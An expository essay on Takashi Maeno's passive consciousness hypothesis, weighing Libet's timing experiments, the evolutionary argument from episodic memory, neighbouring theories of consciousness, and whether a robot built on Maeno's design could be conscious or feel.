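# Takashi Maeno's Passive Consciousness Hypothesis and the Case for Conscious Robots

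## What the passive consciousness hypothesis says

The passive consciousness hypothesis (受動意識仮説) is a theory of the human mind that the Japanese roboticist Takashi Maeno put forward in 2004. According to Maeno, unconscious processes in the brain perceive, feel, decide and move the body, and consciousness does not direct what a person does. Consciousness receives some of the results of these processes slightly late, experiences them as its own doing, and passes them on to memory. Maeno's *ロボットの身体と心を作る* ("Making the Bodies and Minds of Robots"), a short account of his laboratory's work, describes consciousness as merely a function for receiving unconscious results "passively and concomitantly", experiencing them and remembering them as episodes, and concludes that it may therefore be possible to make a mind for a robot.

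Maeno trained as a mechanical engineer and came to the study of the mind through robotics. He worked at Canon from 1986 to 1995 and then moved to Keio University, according to the university's profile *Takashi MAENO*. In Asama, Yamada and colleagues' *人と共存するロボットを目指して* ("Toward Robots That Coexist with People"), a 2006 round table of roboticists, he said that he first worked on ultrasonic motors and touch sensors and studied how earthworms and caterpillars move. He then wanted to combine the parts, which led him to build robot hands, and this work made him curious about minds. His work on touch had already given him a small example of what interested him. A person holding an object feels that it is smooth or rough while adjusting the grip, without noticing, so that it does not slip. Maeno's slides *幸福とイノベーションの関係* ("How Happiness and Innovation Relate") date his work on the mind from 2000 and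 his work on happiness, later his main field, from 2008.

In the subtitle of his 2004 book, *脳はなぜ「心」を作ったのか* (*Why Did the Brain Make the "Mind"?*), Maeno promises to solve the riddle of "I". He wanted to explain why a brain made of separate circuits produces a single "I" that seems to be in command, and what such an "I" is for. He restated the argument two years later in *意識の起源と進化* ("The Origin and Evolution of Consciousness"), an essay for the intellectual monthly *Gendai Shisō*. He also admits there to a private motive, which was to learn where his own consciousness came from and where it would go.

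Following the philosopher David Chalmers, Maeno distinguishes functional from phenomenal consciousness. Functional consciousness is what consciousness does, which for Maeno is only to attend to what one is now doing and experiencing. A driver who has been thinking about dinner turns this attention to her driving when she suddenly notices that she is heading for the office on a Sunday. Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of experience, such as how a cut finger hurts. Philosophers call the individual felt qualities qualia. Maeno's example is the fresh, juicy look of an apple, which a diagram could leave out even if it completely explained the function of consciousness. The model below describes functional consciousness.

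The theory relies on the concept of episodic memory, which is memory of events in one's own life, such as having eaten a fried egg this morning. Knowing that eggs are food is a different kind of memory because it isn't tied to a particular event. The skill of cracking an egg is also a different kind of memory.

### From a reach to a memory

Maeno explains the mechanism using the act of reaching for an object, such as a cup of coffee on a desk. He describes the brain as many simple modules working in parallel, each with its own narrow job. He calls them "little people" (小びと) and apologises for the crudeness of the image. The explanation is less circular than it sounds, because these little people are only circuits with simple functions. A single little person who understood everything would need another one inside his own head.

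Some of these modules move the arm. The simplest method is feedback, in which the brain extends the hand, checks its position by sight, and pushes further if it has stopped short or pulls back if it has gone too far. This is slow, and the hand may wobble around the cup. A faster method uses an inverse model, which starts from the desired result (hand on cup) and calculates the muscle force needed to produce it. The arm then goes straight to the cup, but misses if someone moves the cup in the meantime. A forward model predicts where a given force will take the hand. The brain can rehearse a movement by connecting the two models in a loop. The inverse model calculates a force, the forward model predicts the outcome, and the brain uses the error to correct the force before any muscle moves. Maeno took this scheme from the neuroscientist Mitsuo Kawato. He grants that the loop resembles thinking,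 but insists that "thinking" is a metaphor here because the loop doesn't need consciousness.

On Maeno's view, the modules that recognise the cup, register thirst and form the intention to drink work unconsciously, just like those that control the reach. At the round table with Asama and colleagues, he said that intellect, feeling and will all well up from the unconscious in the same way, and that people merely feel as though they were deciding. He gave emotion no special rank, saying that it colours the qualia. He was more careful in the abstract of his robotics paper, *How to Make a Conscious Robot* (2005), where he wrote that intellect, feelings and willpower are "presumably processed in the unconscious system". The "presumably" is needed because everyday experience makes it easy to believe that an arm can find a cup without supervision, but gives much less support to the same claim about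 a decision to leave a job. The animals in Maeno's essay that manage without consciousness are also doing fairly simple things: a moth steers into a lamp, and an insect returns to a place where it found food.

The modules favour different actions. Thirst is a reason to pick up the cup, a half-typed sentence is a reason to leave the hands on the keyboard, and the steam is a reason to wait. Maeno calls the process that settles this a democracy of the little people. The outcome organises itself from the bottom up, without consciousness dictating it. In this case thirst wins and the hand reaches for the cup.

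Consciousness comes in only at this point. Maeno calls the system that monitors the body's resulting actions, such as walking, talking or eating, Module A. Its front half is functional consciousness, which attends to the most important part of the result and experiences it. Its back half sends "I did such and such" to episodic memory. Maeno suspects that functional consciousness is closely tied to short-term memory, because "what I am doing now" has to cover a stretch of time. For example, an arm's position at a single instant does not amount to reaching for a cup.

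Thirst, the sight of the cup, the plan for the arm and the first movement overlapped in the brain, but the person experiences them as a story in which one event follows another: I felt like some coffee, I saw the cup, I reached for it. In slides for a public dialogue with the political philosopher Masaya Kobayashi, Kobayashi and Maeno (2013), *白熱対談「公共哲学×SDM」東西世界観の統合* ("Public Philosophy × SDM: Integrating Eastern and Western Worldviews"), Maeno wrote that parallel processing becomes a serial experience "with suitable timing", and he added a word that means reliving something after the event (追体験). The intention comes before the movement in the story, so it looks like the cause. Maeno thinks this is an illusion created by the story, and he cites Benjamin Libet's 1983 experiment on the timing of intentions as evidence.

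If the person hesitated, the modules would still weigh the coffee against the sentence, and consciousness would register the process without influencing it. An hour later the person can report having had coffee at the desk, and Maeno holds that the whole arrangement exists to produce that record.

### The president and the company historian

The 2013 slides compare two diagrams of the mind that contain the same elements, including perception, emotion and intention. In the older diagram, consciousness integrates and controls these elements. In Maeno's, it only observes what the unconscious has produced, and episodic memory appears next to it. He then uses three comparisons to illustrate the change.

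The first comes from office life. In the old model, consciousness is a "one-man" president who decides everything himself, including when the arm moves. In the new one, it is the head of the office that compiles the company history, a post with a reputation in Japan for going to people with no influence. This person records the action some time after it happens.

This is the best of the three because it describes what consciousness does as well as what it doesn't do. But it leaves out a mistake that is a large part of what Maeno wants to explain. A company historian knows he is not the president, whereas in Maeno's account consciousness writes the history in the first person and mistakes itself for the president.

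Maeno's contrast between dictatorship and majority vote conveys that nobody is in charge, but "vote" should not be taken literally. Neither the slides nor the 2006 essay gives a rule for counting votes, so it is unclear, for example, how strong thirst must be to outweigh the urge to finish a half-typed sentence.

Maeno's last comparison is with astronomy. He calls the usual view, which puts consciousness at the centre of the world, a geocentric theory of the mind (心の天動説), and his own a heliocentric one (心の地動説). In his version, the body connects with the world, unconscious processing builds the outline of each action from below, and consciousness plays a supporting part. The comparison doesn't prove his view, since plenty of wrong theories have also demoted something from the centre. It is still useful because, as the psychologists Peter Halligan and David Oakley explain in Interalia Magazine's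 *A social evolutionary purpose for consciousness*, the geocentric model lasted as long as it did because it explained most of what people could see from Earth. The feeling of being in command could likewise be mistaken, even if it is universal and convincing.

### Two meanings of "passive"

How radical the hypothesis is depends on what "passive" means. It may mean that consciousness does not choose the present action, since the modules have already determined it by the time consciousness registers it. Or it may mean that consciousness has no effects at all, so a person without it would behave exactly the same way for life.

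Maeno's claim about memory is compatible only with the weaker reading, although his vocabulary often suggests the stronger one. The word translated above as "concomitantly" (随伴的) shares its root with the Japanese term for epiphenomenalism, the doctrine that consciousness does nothing, and in the 2005 abstract the conscious system "just monitors". But suppose a person who would otherwise reach for the same cup again remembers finishing the coffee ten minutes ago. The person now leaves the cup alone or gets up to make more. The memory of that particular event changed what the modules did, and on Maeno's account the memory exists because Module A attended to the event and stored it. Consciousness therefore indirectly helped prevent the second reach, though it had no part in choosing the first. Maeno's own example is an animal that ate everything at feeding place A yesterday, found the food at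 B going bad this morning, and so tries C today.

The stronger reading fails even if consciousness only supplies the memory and it is the memory that affects behaviour. Maeno argues that memory this rich cannot come about without the function of consciousness, and a step that an outcome depends on is one of its causes. He also explains the existence of consciousness by its usefulness in evolution, and natural selection cannot favour something that makes no difference.

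The word "attend" also leaves it unclear whether consciousness or the modules select what is recorded. Module A singles out the most noteworthy part of what is going on, and whatever it passes over will be missing from the record. If consciousness makes the selection, it is less passive than the hypothesis's name suggests. If the modules make it, for instance because the strongest signal gets through, then attention is one more result that consciousness receives. The second answer fits the hypothesis better, but Maeno does not explain in the essay how the selection works.

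### Neighbouring theories

Several better-known theories also deny that consciousness controls behavior, and the most extreme is epiphenomenalism. In 1874, Thomas Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which the engine sounds but which contributes nothing to the engine's work. Maeno agrees that the brain produces conscious experience and that the experience does not drive actions such as reaching. But he thinks that consciousness, unlike the whistle, leaves a record that can be used later. He may also think that the feeling of consciousness has an effect, because he suspects that it cannot be separated from the function.

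Halligan and Oakley are closer to Huxley. They deny outright that subjective awareness causes anything, and describe it as something the brain generates to accompany the outputs of unconscious systems. Like Maeno, they deny that consciousness controls behaviour from above and look for another evolutionary purpose it might serve. For Halligan and Oakley, the outputs that awareness accompanies serve other people by letting beliefs, feelings and ideas spread through a group, whereas Maeno's record serves its owner first. The animal choosing among feeding places would benefit from the record even if it never communicated with others.

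Illusionism is a thesis about qualia, and someone could accept it while believing that consciousness controls everything the mind does. Its defenders, including the philosopher Keith Frankish, hold that experience only seems to have special felt qualities, and that we need to explain why it seems that way. Maeno likewise calls qualia illusions. Yet he can imagine a robot with all the functions of consciousness and no qualia, whereas a strict illusionist would say that such a robot lacks nothing that humans have. Maeno also regards the way neural networks produce qualia as an unsolved problem.

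Daniel Dennett's multiple drafts model, from *Consciousness Explained* (1991), resembles Maeno's in having many simple processes and no central commander. Dennett argued against what he called the Cartesian theatre, a place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner audience. In his model, the brain keeps revising many coexisting versions of what is happening, and none becomes conscious at an exact moment. Maeno's model still has a spectator, module A, which receives results at a definite stage, after the other modules have finished and before memory begins. Dennett would probably ask what this spectator adds to the processing already done.

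The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella's passive frame theory has the most similar name. Like Maeno, Morsella holds that unconscious processes create the contents of consciousness, and that consciousness neither reasons nor decides. But Morsella thinks consciousness plays a part in action as it happens. When two urges compete for the same muscles, as when someone carries a dish that is too hot to hold and too expensive to drop, the conscious "frame" presents both urges to the system that controls voluntary movement, so that each can influence what the hands do. In Maeno's account, the modules settle such conflicts among themselves, and consciousness comes in only after the person has put down or dropped the dish.

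Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, starts from nearly the same architecture as Maeno's: many specialized unconscious processes compete, and only a little content becomes conscious at a time. In Baars's theory, that content is sent to all the other processes at once, which can use it for planning, speech and decisions as well as for memory, whereas in Maeno's model it goes to memory. Suppose a person is reaching for a cup when a colleague says, "That one's mine." If Baars is right, becoming conscious of the remark lets the person use it to redirect the arm, apologize and look for the right cup. If Maeno is right, unconscious modules have already turned the hand around by the time the person becomes conscious of the remark, and the conscious experience is then stored in memory.

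## The two arguments for it: Libet's timing and the evolution of memory

Maeno offers two reasons to think that consciousness comes in only after the unconscious modules have decided what to do. One is a 1983 laboratory result about the timing of intentions. The other is an evolutionary argument that tries to explain what consciousness is for if it doesn't control behavior. The two are independent, so a reader can reject the first and still take the second seriously.

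### Libet's clock

Neuroscientists have known since the 1960s that a slow negative voltage, the readiness potential, can build up over the scalp for a second or more before a person makes a self-paced movement. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked whether awareness of wanting to move begins equally early. They studied six right-handed college students and relied on the data from five, because the sixth student's recordings were poor.

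Each student watched a spot of light circle a small screen marked like a clock face, once every 2.56 seconds. The students let the spot go round once and then flicked the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt the urge. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the forearm timed the muscle's activity, and electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity. Libet and colleagues could not get a usable readiness potential from a single movement, so they averaged the recordings from forty movements at a time.

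| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, with some planning of movements | about 1,000 ms |
| Readiness potential begins, with no planning reported | about 550 ms |
| Student becomes aware of wanting to move | about 200 ms |
| Student becomes aware of actually moving | about 85 ms |

The 0.35-second gap that Maeno cites is between the start of the readiness potential before unplanned movements and the awareness of wanting to move. In five of the 37 series, the potential started late, and the gap shrank to under 100 ms by one measure of its onset but stayed above 300 ms by another. To check the clock method, the students also timed a faint pulse to the hand, and on average they placed it about 50 ms too early. Correcting for that error moves the awareness of wanting closer to the movement and generally widens the gap.

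The last row of the table is odd because people reported moving before the muscle was active. Libet and colleagues suggested that people were aware of the brain's outgoing signal rather than the hand's movement. This would fit Maeno's hypothesis quite well, because a forward model predicts a movement before it happens.

### From 0.35 seconds to a mere observer

On a 2013 slide, Maeno moves in a few lines from Libet's gap to the conclusion that free will is an illusion. That conclusion depends on four assumptions. The readiness potential must mark a decision the brain has already made, and the clock reading must mark when the conscious intention actually begins. An intention that arrives late must also have no effect on the action, and flicking a finger must be representative of the decisions people make.

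The slide describes the readiness potential as the moment when the command goes out to the muscles, but Libet did not measure that moment. He and his colleagues wrote that the brain had begun to initiate the act, or at least to prepare for it. They also mentioned a separate "motor potential", known from other studies, that starts only about 50 ms before the muscle becomes active. If that later signal is the nearest thing to a muscle command, the students' wish to move came about 150 ms before the command, and the slide has the order backwards.

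Maeno could make the weaker claim that preparation was under way, even if the command had not been given. But in 2012 the neuroscientists Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that much of the apparent preparation might be noise. In their model, a level of neural activity x changes at each small time step Δt by (I − kx)Δt plus a random amount. I is a weak, constant push that comes from having agreed to move at some point, and k is a leak that pulls the activity back down. x fluctuates below a threshold most of the time, and the hand moves when x crosses it. An experimenter who lines up forty crossings and averages the activity before them will get a smooth ramp, because activity has to rise before it crosses. The start of that ramp therefore need not mark a decision.

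They tested the model in a second experiment, in which people pressed a button at will but sometimes heard a sound that meant they had to press it at once. If activity drifts up and down all the time, the quickest responses should come when it is already near the threshold, so a slow negative drift should precede them even though people couldn't predict the sound. The review *Free Will and Neuroscience* reports that the experiment confirmed this, and concludes that the neural decision to move comes much later than Libet thought.

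Libet and his colleagues anticipated a version of this objection in their 1983 paper. They considered a "random-walk" model with a threshold and replied that something must still tip the random process towards movement when the readiness potential begins, so the brain would be starting the act unconsciously anyway. Schurger's model needs no such trigger, because a constant push and ordinary noise are enough to produce the ramp. Noise crossing a threshold is still an unconscious process, so the model does not make consciousness the source of the decision. But it does remove Maeno's evidence that the brain had decided a third of a second before the person knew.

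Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, replaced the model's standard noise with noise that is correlated over time, as it is in real brains. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, let people skip a dull wait either when they chose or when told to. Brain activity became more alike from trial to trial before the chosen skips than before the instructed ones, which looks like a consistent process of preparation. An accumulator can also reproduce this, but only if its noise falls before the action too. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, were still trying to determine which part of such models accounts for their results. Maeno's argument requires the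 early readiness potential to be preparation, but as of 2026 researchers have not settled how much of it is preparation and how much is drift.

The clock reading has its own problem because the students reported it from memory. Libet and colleagues admitted that an earlier phase of the conscious urge might exist and leave no reportable trace. They had no evidence for such a phase but could not exclude it. This matters to Maeno because he treats consciousness as the front end of a memory system, and the students reported only what had reached memory.

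Even if the times are right and the brain does start first, the intention could still cause the movement. Haggard and Libet later spelled out the inference that if the intention follows the readiness potential, it must be "a consequence of brain activity, rather than the cause of it". But an event can be both an effect and a cause, like the middle domino in a row. Libet himself thought that consciousness had 150 to 200 ms in which to veto the movement, and his students did report urges that they had called off. Maeno would presumably say that unconscious modules produce the veto as well. They may, but the 1983 experiment can't show it, because the method used muscle activity to line up the recordings, and a vetoed movement produces none.

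Libet also studied only simple hand movements. He told the students to let the urge to move appear by itself, without planning, and nothing depended on when they moved. Libet and colleagues said that their evidence did not rule out conscious control where a person deliberates first. Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019) studied choices with something at stake. Their participants pressed a button to choose between two charities. In some trials the choice affected which charity might receive a donation, and in others both stood to get the same amount either way. The usual readiness potential appeared before the choices that made no difference and was absent, or nearly so, before the ones that did. This doesn't prove that consciousness made the important choices, but it does mean that we can't assume Libet's result applies to a decision such as leaving a job.

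### What Maeno can keep without Libet

Without the 0.35 seconds, Maeno would still have a fair amount of evidence that people act without conscious guidance. Budson, Richman and Kensinger present much of it in *Consciousness as a Memory System* (2022), where they propose a theory very close to his. They describe a patient with brain damage who could not report the size or shape of objects in front of her, yet opened her hand to the right width when she picked them up. Maeno's story about the coffee cup is almost the same. They also note that a professional baseball player has about 125 ms after the pitch to decide whether to swing, while by some estimates a conscious sensation takes around 500 ms to form.

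Other cases suggest that the brain assembles an experience late and then dates it earlier. An experimenter taps someone's arm five times at the wrist, three times near the elbow and twice near the shoulder, and the person feels a series of hops up the arm. The brain cannot place a hop between wrist and elbow until the elbow taps have arrived, so the experience must form after the events it seems to accompany. This supports Maeno's claim that people relive parallel processing as a tidy sequence, and the evidence doesn't depend on a clock or a readiness potential.

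All of these cases involve fast movements or fractions of a second. They make it plausible that consciousness doesn't control hand movements, but Maeno has no comparable evidence on whether an hour of conscious worrying affects what someone does next week.

### The argument from evolution

Maeno's other argument, in the 2006 essay, starts from the idea that evolution is a hasty reworking of existing structures. He compares it to hammering a ship into the shape of a car, or plugging yet another lead into an overloaded socket. A bird's wing, for example, is a reworked foreleg. These changes add functions that help an animal adapt, but they also leave waste behind. Maeno holds that this waste always either accompanies something useful or survives from an ancestor, as the human tailbone does. Evolution should therefore not produce a wholly new structure that is useless and accompanies nothing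 useful.

He then argues that consciousness could have evolved with episodic memory, but not with control. Feedback, inverse models and forward models let an animal eat when it finds food, remember where its nest is and work out which of two paths is shorter, all without consciousness. An animal with episodic memory can also remember particular events. This helps it keep track of food supplies that run out or rot, and recall what it did with whom, which is useful in dealing with friends and enemies.

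To store "I did this", however, a brain first needs Module A, which picks out "I am doing this". Maeno thinks Module A could have evolved easily, because a forward model already stores what follows from what and would need only a modest change to store a chain of events over time. Since functional consciousness is the front half of Module A, he concludes that it evolved for the sake of episodic memory.

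The best supported part of this argument is that episodic memory is useful. Budson and colleagues cite a 1994 study in which people with impaired episodic memory had trouble learning from their own errors, even though their unconscious memory was close to normal.

The claim about control is weaker, because Maeno applies a stricter test to control than to memory. He argues that an animal gains nothing by *feeling* itself eat or choose if its neural circuits would give the same result anyway. The same argument applies to memory, since a phone can log where its owner went and when, presumably without feeling anything. Maeno can reply that by functional consciousness he means only the picking-out, with or without any feeling. That reply preserves the link between Module A and consciousness, but makes it nearly true by definition.

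Maeno also confuses being sufficient for episodic memory with having no other use. He says that consciousness is necessary for episodic memory, and that to show it is also sufficient he has to rule out any other use for it. But sufficiency would mean that every creature with functional consciousness also has episodic memory, whether or not consciousness has other uses. His claims that consciousness is necessary for episodic memory, that it is sufficient for it, and that it has no other use therefore have to be judged on different evidence.

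### Birds and bees

Food-caching birds provide a way to test whether episodic memory needs consciousness. Maeno describes an experiment in which birds hid food in two places, A and B. The food at A was tastier but rotted within days. The birds returned to A at first, but went to B once the food at A had had time to spoil. They seemed to remember what they had hidden, where and when.

Maeno concedes that the bird might know as a general fact that this food lasts three days, and have an unconscious timer running since it hid the food. It would then need no experience of hiding anything. So he claims only that consciousness is necessary and sufficient for episodic memory so advanced that no unconscious method could produce it.

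The concession weakens his argument more than he seems to notice. The "necessary" half of the narrower claim is close to a tautology, since memory that can't be had without consciousness requires consciousness. The concession also undercuts his example of why episodic memory was useful, the animal choosing among feeding places, because a few stored facts and some timers might manage that too. If so, the advantage meant to explain consciousness has to come from richer kinds of memory, such as recalling a quarrel and who took whose side, and the essay gives no animal evidence about those.

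Maeno thinks insects are not conscious, because they have no episodic memory and therefore no use for consciousness, though he grants that no one can ask an insect. Researchers often call what-where-when memory in animals "episodic-like", to avoid claiming that the animal relives anything, and the psychologist Madan (2023), in *Memory and Consciousness*, cites a study of honeybees among his references for the term. If that kind of memory is a sign of consciousness, bees may be conscious. If an unconscious timer can explain the memory of bees, it can explain that of birds too, and Maeno loses his main reason for thinking that some birds are conscious.

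### People who cannot form new memories

Severe amnesia tests the claim in the other direction. Henry Molaison, long known as H.M., lost the ability to form new episodic memories after surgeons removed parts of his brain, including much of the hippocampus on both sides. The musician Clive Wearing lost it after a brain infection. Both were awake, talked to people and reacted to their surroundings. Madan uses their cases to show that consciousness can exist without episodic memory, and he quotes Budson and colleagues agreeing that damage to the hippocampus doesn't seem to disrupt consciousness in the ordinary sense.

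Maeno brings up a similar case himself. He compares life without episodic memory to dementia, and mentions a person who lost this kind of memory and twenty years later still behaves as if no time had passed. But that person is presumably conscious of a good deal, which works against his conclusion that creatures without episodic memory have no functional consciousness.

Maeno could reasonably reply that the injury may have destroyed the back half of Module A, which stores events, and spared the front half, which attends to them, much as a camera with no memory card still forms an image. On this view amnesia is not evidence about why consciousness evolved, so Maeno can keep his account of its origin, though he has to give up the sufficiency claim. He would also have to explain what the surviving half does for the patient. Following a conversation for half a minute looks like a use of consciousness,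 even though it leaves no lasting memory. Maeno suspects that functional consciousness is tied to short-term memory, so he could count this as memory too, but then consciousness would no longer be only a preliminary to the lasting record.

### An original purpose or the only one

The remaining claim is that consciousness has no other use. Maeno defends it by saying that he has thought about the question for years and can't think of one. This is honest but weak evidence, especially since other theorists have proposed several uses, including settling conflicts between urges and making information available to the whole brain. Yet his case against insect consciousness depends on this claim, because an insect could well benefit from consciousness if it did something besides feeding episodic memory.

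Maeno does consider one rival idea, that consciousness arose for language. He answers that some animals have episodic memory without language, and that people can be conscious of things they haven't put into words. But the second point would also rule out his own view that consciousness is for memory, since Clive Wearing was conscious of things he would never remember.

Budson and colleagues avoid the problem by separating what consciousness first evolved to do from what it does now. They agree with Maeno that it began as part of episodic memory, and that the brain decides and acts unconsciously while people experience a memory of the decision. But they think episodic memory is valuable because it lets people recombine the past to imagine the future. Someone who remembers finding good berries near a cave and being chased by a bear there can picture both at once and plan accordingly. They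 argue that evolution later co-opted consciousness for problem-solving, abstract reasoning and language. This fits Maeno's own picture of evolution better than his conclusion does, because if forelegs can become wings, a memory system can presumably take on new functions too.

Their version is also less passive than Maeno's, because conscious thought can contribute before an action. They imagine a thirsty person who can reach a spring only by crossing either a meadow full of snakes or a stretch of lava on floating rocks. The person first consciously reviews what they know about snakes and lava, and the unconscious brain can use the result when it makes the final choice. Their theory doesn't depend on Libet's result, which they cite as something it would explain, and they accept that Schurger's explanation of the readiness potential may be right.

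The experiments most relevant to Budson and colleagues' theory predate it. In a 2017 study, people guessed the position of a target they said they had not seen, and did better than chance after a delay. In a 2021 study, images masked too heavily to be seen sped up some participants' later judgements, apparently through brain areas that serve episodic memory, though their accuracy stayed at chance. Budson and colleagues call such results problematic, but reply that the participants may have been dimly conscious of the images, or that no "true" episodic memory had formed. Madan objects to the second reply because he thinks conscious recall is only one part of episodic memory, which can work without it. Maeno defended his claim against the evidence from birds in much the same way, by raising the standard for what counts as the relevant kind of memory.

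Since 2022 other researchers have mostly extended the theory. The commentary *Blurred Lines* (2023) welcomes it as a way to understand the odd timing of conscious experience, and Budson and Paller apply it to dreaming in *Memory, Sleep, Dreams, and Consciousness*. Neither work experimentally tests whether consciousness began as part of memory.

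## Could a robot built this way be conscious?

After his 2004 book, Maeno published a paper for engineers in the *Journal of the Robotics Society of Japan* in January 2005. Its abstract makes four claims about the human mind. The unconscious is a recurrent network, whose outputs loop back as inputs, and it consists of many distributed subsystems. Intellect, feelings and willpower presumably belong to this network. The conscious system monitors the network's results, experiences them afterwards, models them and memorises them. The vivid qualities that the conscious system seems to feel are illusions "defined in the brain". Maeno builds an algorithm on these claims and concludes that a conscious robot mind "can be made" with it.

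The abstract doesn't spell out the algorithm, but it can be reconstructed from Maeno's later texts, though the details may differ from the original. In the diagram on Maeno's 2013 slides, the senses feed unconscious modules, including forward and inverse models, that handle perception, movement and memory. The modules select an action, and then Module A takes over. According to the summary of Maeno's 2009 lecture *ヒトとロボットの心* ("The Minds of Humans and Robots"), Module A builds a serial model of the results, has a "virtual" experience based on that model, and stores the experience in episodic memory. Stored episodes can then influence what the modules do next time.

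In the lecture summary, Maeno presents this order as a way around the binding problem, the question of how a brain that handles colour, shape and movement in different places experiences one red cup. In his design, the unconscious combines everything before consciousness receives it, so he doesn't have to explain how Module A would do the combining. But whoever builds the robot still has to solve the problem in the unconscious modules.

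### "I decided to recharge"

Suppose a household robot has 15% of its battery left when its owner asks for a cup from the kitchen. One module would send it to fetch the cup, and another would send it to the charger. Maeno gives no rule for choosing between them, so assume that each module's activity suppresses the other's, and that the first module to become clearly more active controls the wheels.

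| Time after the request | What happens in the robot |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The request activates the fetching module; the low battery has already activated the charging module |
| 0.3 s | The charging module pulls ahead |
| 0.4 s | An inverse model calculates the turn, and the wheels start to move |
| 0.7 s | Module A registers the turn, the low battery and the unfetched cup, and arranges them as a story |
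| 0.9 s | Module A writes "I noticed my battery was low, so I decided to recharge" to episodic memory |

The stored story puts the decision before the turn, but the robot produced the sentence about deciding half a second after its wheels began to move. If an engineer disconnected Module A, the robot would drive to the charger just the same, but it would have no answer when the owner asked why there was no cup. It also would not have learned from the episode, whereas a robot that remembered the owner's annoyance might charge itself earlier the next afternoon.

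It is less clear why the entry should contain an "I". The robot could store "charging beat fetching, 0.8 to 0.6", which is more accurate and at least as useful for planning. Maeno might answer that a brain with billions of neurons can't keep such a log, and that a short story with a single character is a summary that needs few resources. That would justify using "I" as a label, but the label doesn't by itself give the robot the sense that it made the decision.

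In *「自分は自由な行為者だ」という実感をもったロボットを制作するために* ("Toward Building a Robot with the Sense That 'I Am a Free Agent'"), the philosopher Masayoshi Shibata (2021) argues that people put together the feeling of being free from other experiences, such as doing what they want, being able to stop, having several options, and thinking afterwards that they could have done otherwise. He doesn't think it is a single distinct quality like a bitter taste. None of these experiences requires a will that escapes cause and effect, so he thinks a robot could feel free too. The charging robot already has some of the ingredients, since it had two options and could represent the one it didn't take. But Shibata's list also includes bodily sensations, emotions and moods, and a robot that has these only as numbers may not feel free.

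### Fifty sensors for every motor

In a short 2005 account of his laboratory, Maeno wrote that a human has about 100,000 motor neurons, which drive the muscles, 5 million sensory neurons, and 100 billion other neurons that process information internally. He said the humanoid and pet robots of the day merely looked like living things, because they reproduced only the muscles, the motor neurons and a few of the neurons that control them.

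Maeno suggests giving a robot about 50 sensors for each actuator, the part that moves a joint, because five million divided by 100,000 is 50. A robot with 30 actuators would need 1,500 sensors. The same arithmetic for internal processing gives a million neurons for each motor neuron, or 30 million for that robot.

The comparison is a sensible reason to work on touch, as Maeno's laboratory did, but it is weak evidence about what a mind needs. Later counts found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, about 69 billion of them in the cerebellum, where Maeno locates the inverse models that guide the arm without consciousness. Module A might need very few of the remaining neurons.

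Maeno hoped that a robot with a mind would do more than obey orders, and would find purposes and meaning in its actions by itself. It is odd to expect this from passive consciousness, since on his view any new purposes would come from the modules.

Maeno's laboratory built several things that belong in the unconscious half of the design, but the conscious half seems to have remained a proposal up to 2008. Keio University's *前野隆司 著書・論文・学会発表リスト(2008年度まで)* ("Takashi Maeno: Books, Papers and Conference Presentations to Fiscal 2008") includes a motor controlled by a neural network serving as an inverse model, a method by which a real robot learned to move using "motor imagery", and work on controlling a grip unconsciously. Most of the other titles concern ultrasonic motors, touch sensors and robot hands. Of the 63 journal articles, only the 2005 paper mentions a robot's mind in its title, and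 none of the journal or conference paper titles describes a robot with Module A or an episodic memory.

### From function to feeling

If someone built the charging robot, Maeno would need three premises to conclude that it is conscious in the full sense: that the function of consciousness is to attend to what one is doing and prepare it for memory, that engineers can build a system with that function, and that any system with that function also has feeling.

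The first premise depends on the argument about episodic memory, which has the gaps already described. The second is the safest. In the 2006 essay, Maeno expects such a system to be easy to make once information processing and neural networks improve, and the household example needs no unusual components. The case for a robot that feels anything therefore rests mainly on the third premise, and Maeno's own examples raise problems for it.

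Maeno distinguishes two kinds of philosophical zombie. The older kind looks and behaves exactly like a human but has no phenomenal consciousness. He can easily imagine this kind, and thinks future robots will probably be like it if engineers master the function of consciousness before anyone learns how to produce qualia. Such a robot could tell its owner that this apple is the sweetest it has ever had, or that last year's sunset was romantic, without ever having felt the sweetness or romance. The second kind, which comes from Chalmers, also matches a human in its neural activity, down to which neurons fire, but still feels nothing. Maeno says he cannot imagine this kind, however hard he tries.

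His longest example of the first kind is a robot that appears to be in pain. It grimaces, writhes and begs for medicine. It protests if someone suggests that it is lying, and if asked about the pain an hour ago, it answers that the pain was worse then and that it nearly fainted. It has no pain qualia now and had none an hour ago, but nothing in it registers its reports as false. No outside observer could tell that the reports were false either, and Maeno admits he doubts whether one could still say flatly that such a robot has no pain. He adds that it would seem simpler to let the robot really hurt, but nobody yet knows how to make qualia.

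A year earlier, the abstract had stated that a conscious robot mind can be made. The two statements are compatible only if "conscious" in the abstract means functionally conscious. An engineer may accept that use of the word, but the essay will disappoint a reader who expects from the title "How to Make a Conscious Robot" that the robot will have feelings.

The pain robot is also a counterexample to the third premise. Maeno's hunch is that function and feeling are inseparable, a view he calls identity theory, though he concedes that it seems to be losing support among philosophers. If he were right, a robot with the function but not the feeling would be impossible. He could reply that the feeling comes with the function only when the right kind of neural network carries it out. But then Module A would not be enough, and the builder would also have to copy some further feature of the brain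 that Maeno can't name.

Maeno suggests that phenomenal consciousness may be a forward model of other parts of the brain. Neural networks can reproduce patterns that words and symbols can't capture, as the forward model of an arm does. He knows that this explains too little, and advises unconvinced readers to try using artificial neural networks, which may help them picture what he does, but many people have used them since 2006 and still disagree about this.

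Maeno also supports the third premise with an evolutionary argument. He asks the reader to replace the robot with an animal that evolved to writhe and complain in exactly the same way without feeling pain. Humans might have to build a robot in this roundabout way because they don't know how to produce qualia, but if neural networks can produce real pain, it would be more straightforward for evolution to produce an animal that feels it. Maeno says this argument makes the idea easier to grasp but doesn't prove anything.

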